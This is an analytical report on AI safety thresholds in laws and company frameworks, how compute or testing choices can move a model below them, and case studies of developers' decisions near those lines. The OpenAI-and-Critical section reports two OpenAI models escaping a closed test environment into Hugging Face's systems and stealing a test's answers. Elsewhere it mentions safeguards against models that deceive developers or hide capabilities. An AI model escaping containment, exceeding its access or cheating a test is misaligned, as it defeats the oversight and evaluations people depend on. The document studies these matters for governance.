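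Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, keeping a model inside the company does much less to reduce the safeguards required at the Critical capability level than at High, because Critical also requires safeguards against severe harm during development.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A detailed summary by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model has to pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage:

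- During research, the model works in a closed environment with no internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order.
- During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests how it behaves and how easily staff can monitor it.
- Before external deployment, the company runs more safety tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

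The research stage has the strictest containment of the three, so it is not simply the least demanding. A developer that wants a model to handle everyday office work can't keep it at that stage, but some valuable work needs no internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI mentions setting 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, as an example of how large research projects can be. A developer could get most of the benefit of such work without ever facing the next review. OpenAI limits this to some extent by monitoring everything its frontier models do at the research stage.

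OpenAI has also proposed a boundary within training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and feedback. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

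One of Anthropic's thresholds depends directly on how an AI system is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A company could stay below this threshold by giving the same model less access. Unlike using a weak test, this would make the model less dangerous in practice.

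Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework likewise extended safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A small internal trial would then be the neighbouring category, outside the reviews, though it would also expose the company to less risk.

### The unpublished US framework

A developer can aim for the less burdensome side of a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, describes the order as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models.

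The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and even who has access to its text.

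Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

The case for calling it licensing depends on the government's other powers. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models before implementing the order. It then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration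 approves releases.

"Licensing in practice" seems fair if developers expect similar pressure when they refuse a review. Refusing would then be legal but would put them at a serious disadvantage. Outsiders can't identify which neighbouring category would burden developers least, because they don't know which models are too weak to need a review or what a developer agrees to when it takes part. Developers who have seen the framework may know both.

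### The rules side by side

The table gives the main boundary in each rule. The neighbouring categories are inferences from the rules and indicate what an investigator should check.

| Rule | Measure and threshold | Who measures | What changes above it | Cheapest neighbouring category | Existing limit on switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Developer | Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, security | Smaller run with more computing per answer | Fine-tuning counts; Commission can designate smaller models |
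| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, then revenue of $500 million | Developer | Release and incident reports; above the revenue line, a public framework | Smaller run, or a developer with low revenue | Fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue count |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's after amendment | Developer | Safety framework and incident reports | Similar to California's | June 2025 bill counted costly distilled models |
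| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Unclear | Government access before release | Unknown | Government has used export controls separately |
| Anthropic, weapons | Help with known, then new, chemical or biological weapons | Developer | Existing protections, then wider use of them | A finding of less help | For new weapons, baseline fixed at 2023 AI models |
| Anthropic, research | AI replaces researchers or doubles the rate of progress | Developer | Security projects, fuller activity logs, outside review | Crediting staff or compute for the progress | Expected doubling counts; AI need only be a plausible cause |
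| OpenAI, capability | High, then Critical | Developer | Safeguards before release, then also during development | A lower test result, or a risk with no tier | Has placed some unclear cases in the higher tier |
| OpenAI, stage | Move from research to staff use to release | Developer | Safety review and further tests | Useful work at the research stage | Monitoring of all frontier research use |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels for severe harm | Developer | Stronger security and safety reviews | A finding that the model is below the level | Some reviews cover large-scale internal use |

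The developer takes the first measurement in every row except the unpublished one. The EU row differs from the others because a public authority can override the result. An outside reviewer can criticise Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, but the policy does not let the reviewer move a model into another tier, as the Commission can.

Limits on switching are also easier to check for compute thresholds than for capability thresholds. Training records show whether a developer counted the compute it used for fine-tuning, but no record can establish whether a company was cautious enough with unclear results from a biology test.

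The companies' frameworks have begun to gain legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework.

It therefore matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that California's law requires, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own practices, including those that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. There are ordinary reasons to separate the documents, since the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and depend on compute thresholds that the companies' own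 policies don't use. But the separation also lets a company choose where to put each new promise, and breaking one is likely to have milder consequences if it appears only in the voluntary document.

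## Experiments on how far an AI model's measured level can move

A developer that shrinks a training run to stay below a compute threshold loses little if it can make up the lost capability another way. Experiments suggest that it often can, at least in mathematics and programming. The same model can also score much higher on capability tests when testers allow it more computing power.

### Gains without a larger training run

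After training a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining), developers can improve it fairly cheaply, for example by fine-tuning it to use a calculator or letting it try each problem several times. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This gain is C′/C, where C is the number of operations used to train the model before the improvement, and C′ is the estimated number an unimproved model would have needed to match the improved model's test score.

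Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the improvements they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Some improvements also increased the computing needed to run the finished model. Generating 100 solutions and submitting the best one had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but multiplied the computing needed for each answer by about 200.

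The gains often apply to only one kind of task. Fine-tuning on human feedback produced a gain of more than 3,900 in following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. A gain of 5 on one test therefore doesn't make a model as useful overall as one from a training run five times larger.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and then adds improvements with a gain of 5. On the tasks that benefit, the model performs like one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. That is four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, although pretraining used fewer operations than that threshold.

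The source of the gain determines whether the official total also stays below 10^25. The EU counts fine-tuning, so an extra 1 per cent raises the total from 8 × 10^24 to 8.08 × 10^24. The developer could add up to 25 per cent before reaching the threshold. If the gain comes from running the finished model for longer on each answer, the total doesn't change. Under California's higher threshold, the equivalent case would start from 8 × 10^25.

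### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The biggest change since 2023 has been the reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in 2024. Developers make such models by training an existing model further, mostly with reinforcement learning.

In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the gain on mathematics and science tests at about 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Epoch thought the reasoning models had probably needed less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors. The estimate is rough, partly because Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with creative writing, for example, or with guessing where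 someone took a photograph.

Much of the gain came from the longer answers. For one Anthropic model, Epoch attributed roughly half to the extra training and half to the extra computing power per answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in computing power per answer is equivalent to increasing pretraining by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. By that rule, the developer in the example could get its fivefold gain just by using ten times as much computing power per answer.

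According to Ord, the main limit is that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more computing power doesn't help. Cost is another limit, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. For a popular model, ten times the computing power per answer could easily cost more than complying with the rule. But a user can save the long answers for a few important tasks, and a cyberattack might be one of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that reaching a given level of capability becomes very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year.

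More reinforcement learning is a less efficient route. In *How well does RL scale* (October 2025), Ord estimated that a developer needs 10,000 times as much of it to match the benefit of using 100 times as much computing power per answer. He based this on OpenAI charts that had no numbers on the horizontal axis, and Epoch replied that the data were thin and that training methods had probably improved since. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found that returns follow an S-shaped curve and eventually level off.

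How much reinforcement learning improves a model also depends on what the model already knows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that it raised success on the hardest problems by more than 22 percentage points when pretraining had included a limited amount of difficult material, but only slightly when pretraining had already covered much of that material.

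Under a rule that counts all training compute, reinforcement learning noticeably raises a model's total once there is enough of it. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, gave its second model 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its first, starting from the same pretrained model. This post-training used more compute than the pretraining had. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the score on the company's own coding test rose from 38.0 to 44.2 per cent. A rule that counted only pretraining would give both models the same figure, even though the second model's total training compute was more than double its pretraining compute.

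The table applies these estimates to the model with 8 × 10^24 operations of pretraining.

| Improvement | Extra training compute | Total under the EU rule | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a gain of 5 | 1% | 8.08 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Ten times the computing power per answer | None | 8 × 10^24 | About 4 × 10^25 |
| Reasoning training with longer answers | Up to 20% | Up to 9.6 × 10^24 | About 8 × 10^25, but very uncertain |
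| Reinforcement learning as large as the pretraining | 100% | 1.6 × 10^25 | No general estimate |

Only the last improvement takes the model over the threshold, though the European Commission could still place the others in the heavier tier.

### Distillation

In principle, distillation could save even more, because somebody has already paid to train the larger model. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 in one such case, where fine-tuning took about 2.5 per cent of the training compute.

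Later experiments suggest the saving is less dependable. When *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) counted the compute the teacher model uses during distillation, distillation was less compute-efficient than ordinary training in two of the three teacher-student pairings. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared one form of distillation with reinforcement learning and found no outside teacher that passed on its skill efficiently. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), distillation helped the students, but beyond a certain point a stronger teacher helped them less.

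Epoch considers distilled models more brittle and suspects that they do disproportionately well on standard tests. A developer that distilled a model to stay below a threshold might therefore lose more performance in actual use than the test scores suggest.

The legal position is less clear than for fine-tuning. The EU's rule on artificial training data should cover the teacher's answers, but it's less obvious whether the compute used to train the teacher counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which predates the Commission's guidelines, found that the AI Act left the reuse of smaller models unclear. It proposed that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when calculating a reused model's total compute.

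Developers have good reasons to use all these methods even without a threshold, since they make models better or cheaper. Training is also becoming more efficient in general. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 60-fold a year, though this depends on subjective weights. At that rate, a fivefold saving would take less than five months. We should therefore expect that a very capable model will eventually be trained with just under 10^25 operations, whether or not anyone is avoiding the rule.

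### The same model under weak and strong testing

A strong model should cross a capability threshold however its developer made it strong, provided that the tests elicit the capability. One of the simplest ways to vary elicitation is to change how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the model may use. A test usually stops when the model reaches this limit.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger compute budgets than usual. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Each model made five separate attempts at every task with testers telling it whether each answer was correct, and five without that feedback. The table shows the average gain over results at the upper end of the usual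 budget.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
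| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are very uncertain. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so one more problem solved every time would raise a model's score by 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues also scored generously, letting a model submit up to 999 answers and crediting the best one. Gains were larger with feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that learned whether they were right gained 15.5 points, and the others gained 8.3. Someone using a model to answer exam questions rarely has such feedback, but a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked.

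The budget also seems to matter most for hacking. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that the horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. A simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, gives more direct evidence. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

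Long tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a threshold. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that the models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

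AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If its success rate rises by the same amount each time the tokens double, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Suppose a company sets its capability threshold at 20 per cent. The model would score about 17.5 per cent with 10 million tokens and stay in the lower tier, but with 20 million it would score about 23 per cent and move up. The model is the same in both tests, so the lower score is due to the testers allowing it fewer tokens.

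A thorough test of this kind, with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, would cost around $10,000, since AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit. A leading developer could easily afford that, but it might be short of time before a release.

The software around a model can also change its score. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. On a set of programming problems, Cursor measured 73.7 per cent for Composer 2 and 65.1 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's developer had reported 73.0 per cent for Kimi K2.5 on the same test, and Cursor published both figures. The improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whose score for the older model is used.

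More effort at elicitation doesn't always raise a model's measured level. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, February 2026) compared METR's ordinary testing software with the specialised coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Neither tool did significantly better. For one model, METR also raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result. But METR's ordinary set-up was already a serious attempt at elicitation, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a careless test would miss.

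A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model reached its token limit on about 81 per cent of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget produced almost no extra successes. The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement. AISI found that older models gained less from large budgets, and that this began to change with models released around November 2025. Its published comparisons stop at models from April 2026, so today's models could gain more.

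AISI and METR chose these budgets themselves, and neither had a threshold to avoid. Their experiments show how far a developer could lower a score by testing less, but not why any developer picked a particular budget.

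## What AI developers have done near their thresholds

Unlike AISI and METR, developers have thresholds to avoid, and since early 2025 several have made choices at a boundary that saved them work or added to it. A case is good evidence of substitution only if a model or a risk changed category, the new category required less work, and the timing or a statement suggests that the rule caused the change. Other explanations must also fit the evidence less well. The cases below usually show clearly that a choice saved work, but they rarely show what caused it.

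### Releases that came before the safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Within days anyone could use it for free, but Google did not publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. Google said that experimental releases were a limited way to collect feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow. Critics replied that Google had promised the US government in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public models.

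Google linked the missing card to the "experimental" label. But it had already used that label for earlier Gemini models, so the link doesn't show that Google chose the label to delay the card. A company rushing to match its competitors might also have released the model first and written the card later under any label.

OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. This was true in the sense that OpenAI had a better model, the reasoning model o3, which it released two days later with a card. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. If "frontier" means a company's best model, a company preparing a stronger one can exempt almost anything else it releases. Steven Adler,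 a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that system cards were voluntary but called them one of the industry's main tools for transparency. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page a month later.

Each company avoided or postponed a report that it had led people to expect. Neither was avoiding a legal threshold, because both releases came before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025.

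### Changes to the rules themselves

A company that writes its own framework can also remove a category from it. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion and barred the release of any model that still rated High after safeguards. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini wrote more persuasive arguments than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of people, and rated the model Medium for persuasion. It would have considered a result above 95 per cent clearly superhuman. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

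OpenAI said the framework was for severe harms that it could measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded a group to detect political deepfakes, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether revenue was the motive.

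The change removed a possible obstacle to release when scores were fairly close to High, so it is a better candidate for substitution than the missing reports. But OpenAI's reasons for the change are also plausible, and it has not said that it expected a High score. An early 2025 internal forecast of a High score would be strong evidence of substitution.

Anthropic changed the duties that apply above a threshold rather than the categories. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause training, a rule Semafor called a binary trigger. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

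The link to cost is unusually clear here. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause is expensive mainly when other companies don't pause, so the executive was in effect saying that the old rule cost too much.

People also disagree about whether the change broke a promise. An Anthropic insider, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, but conceded that readers could easily have taken the old policy as binding. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

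### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. In the new model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold either.

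So far this looks like the opposite of avoidance. The dispute is about a different safeguard that OpenAI's framework ties to the same rating, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without this safeguard. California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January, so leaving it out could have been illegal.

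OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the safeguard applies only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It admitted that its framework was ambiguous about this and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

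The timing counts against OpenAI because it published the narrower reading together with the first model that benefited from it. The company may still have meant that reading all along, and an earlier draft or internal memo could show that.

OpenAI also treated two kinds of uncertainty differently. It applied the High rating although it could not show that the model was dangerous enough to require it. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this ability. This could be because the safeguards for the High rating were less of a burden. The rating required OpenAI to train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and to send suspicious traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for users. The disputed safeguard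 would have applied to large-scale use inside the company, where it might have slowed OpenAI's research.

But the proxy tests may have been right. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, so the case shows that the rule's meaning was disputed, not that anyone was found to have broken it.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

The argument returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the models had met the definition of Critical.

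The difference mattered because the framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but said a review was under way.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical. He also noted that the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. But the models reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly have repeated its February defence that long-range autonomy was missing.

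In September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, which implies that it had not classified the July models as Critical. By then it had strengthened its monitoring and security. OpenAI may have postponed the label until it could meet the requirements that come with it, or it may have needed two months to investigate. The announcement does show that OpenAI was eventually willing to use the label.

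### Developers that chose the heavier tier

Developers had placed models in a heavier tier on incomplete evidence before GPT-5.3-Codex. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later when it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, as High for biology. By the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was treating its recent models in general as High for biology.

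Both decisions are evidence that developers do not always look for the lighter tier. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because its tests were inconclusive, so a weak test would have done little to help it stay in the lighter tier.

Anthropic did make the tier less demanding, however. About a week before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The safeguards also had a serious gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the automatic filters against biological weapons had been missing from exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded its earlier assessment of its performance. Nothing suggests that it left the filters off on purpose, but the case shows that a model can have less protection than its official tier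 implies.

After all three precautionary decisions (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex), the developer could release its model immediately with safeguards it had already built. Developers may be more willing to accept a stricter tier when they can still release the model. Astra is a counterexample, and four decisions by two companies are too few to show whether this is true.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

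The best-documented case concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Outsiders examined the company's data while it was still unclear whether the threshold had been crossed, and the estimates were extremely close to it.

**Anthropic has met the threshold if three conditions hold.** Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in its best sustained period without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

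Anthropic has changed this threshold more than once. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update since the previous risk report. Three new versions of the whole policy also took effect between late April and early July 2026. With changes this frequent, one will nearly always fall close to an important result, so timing alone is weak evidence that a result caused a change.

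In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to update the public version. In its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

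In the policy's example, progress in a normal year is ninefold, so doubling the pace means 81-fold progress in a year. Speeding it up by a factor of 1.97 would give about 76-fold progress and fall below the threshold, though nobody could measure progress precisely enough to tell this from a doubling.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's public statement was therefore probably true, but it left out how close the judgement was.

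**By October the evidence for a doubling was stronger.** METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure, an index combining many test scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

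The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average that included a relatively slow period for Anthropic, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained period without much help from AI. If that period was 20 per cent faster than the average, a speed-up factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this study, nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she also estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Total progress is the product of training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the pace of progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has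 to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. She raised this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find.

Her figure is close to the result of informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If Cotra's model is roughly right, even a tenfold gain in personal productivity would only just double overall progress, so the polls don't show that Anthropic was far beyond the threshold.

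**Attributing faster progress to causes other than AI would have kept Anthropic below the threshold.** The August report attributed the faster progress of 2025 mainly to such causes. METR agreed that they probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, so the attribution looks honest. By October 2026, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. One researcher at Anthropic still said that hiring was probably the largest factor.

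Anthropic could also have left out models that it used only internally. The strongest model in the August report was Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff already used heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Internal models affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts METR's estimate of 1.9, which includes recent internal models, with Anthropic's earlier published estimate of about 1.7. Anthropic made it harder to leave out unreleased models by covering them in its risk report and giving METR their scores.

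**On 10 November Anthropic announced in the documents for its public share offering that it had met the threshold.** It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. In the original filing of 26 October, the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

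A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future progress.

The determination brought extra duties. Anthropic's plans for this tier include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company also wants its own testers to be better at breaking the safeguards on its released models than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. These plans are much less burdensome than a pause would have been under the old policy, so the February rewrite may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that the threshold had been reached.

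Saying that a crossing is expected also has advantages for the company. It allowed Anthropic to accept the heavier tier without conceding that its models had crossed in July, and investors may like to read that progress is about to double. These are only possible motives, but Anthropic had good reason to act on forecasts, because test results appear only after the research that produced them.

Outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said the redactions prevented it from discussing material that included predictions for future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions also mean that the public couldn't tell if Anthropic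 lowered a forecast to stay below a threshold.

### Training compute near 10^25 and 10^26

The French studies could find a spike at 49 employees because they used exact numbers for a very large set of firms. Epoch AI's database, the main public source on AI training compute, had just over 30 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations by mid-2025, the largest at about 5 × 10^26. If those 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only one or two would fall between the threshold and 1.22 times the threshold, the narrower of the two gaps in the earlier calculation. About five would fall within the wider gap, which extends to 2.03 times the threshold.

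The wider gap might be visible if the values were exact, but most are estimates. Epoch treats even its more confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of about three. Suppose ten developers each stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With errors of that size, nearly half would appear above the threshold in the database and only about one would appear between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, so even strong bunching would be invisible.

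For a few older models, developers published their training compute or enough detail to estimate it. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of training tokens. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1. Neither company stopped at the threshold, though both models date from 2024, before the EU's duties applied. Inflection AI reported about 10^25 for Inflection-2 in November 2023, a few weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. If it had released the same model two years later, that figure would have looked like clear evidence of bunching.

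Spending has also moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation was that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved performance more per unit of compute. California's 10^26 threshold is a less likely explanation, even if GPT-4.5 was above it and GPT-5 below it, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before the governor signed SB 53.

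A developer can't lower its official total just by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since both laws count both. The shift does make outside estimates less accurate. Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's pretraining compute from its parameter and token counts, but developers rarely publish how much reinforcement learning followed.

There is probably little bunching below the thresholds among the largest models. Rough outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2026 at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU threshold and ten times California's, so cutting a run of that size by a few per cent would not bring it below either. In June, Anthropic (2026) even proposed 10^25 operations as part of the threshold for new rules, while warning that dangerous models may need less compute in future. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below a threshold,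 but they may have too few chips to cross it.

### Verdicts

| Case | Verdict | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" | A delayed report; no proof that Google chose the label for that purpose | A finished model card held back at release |
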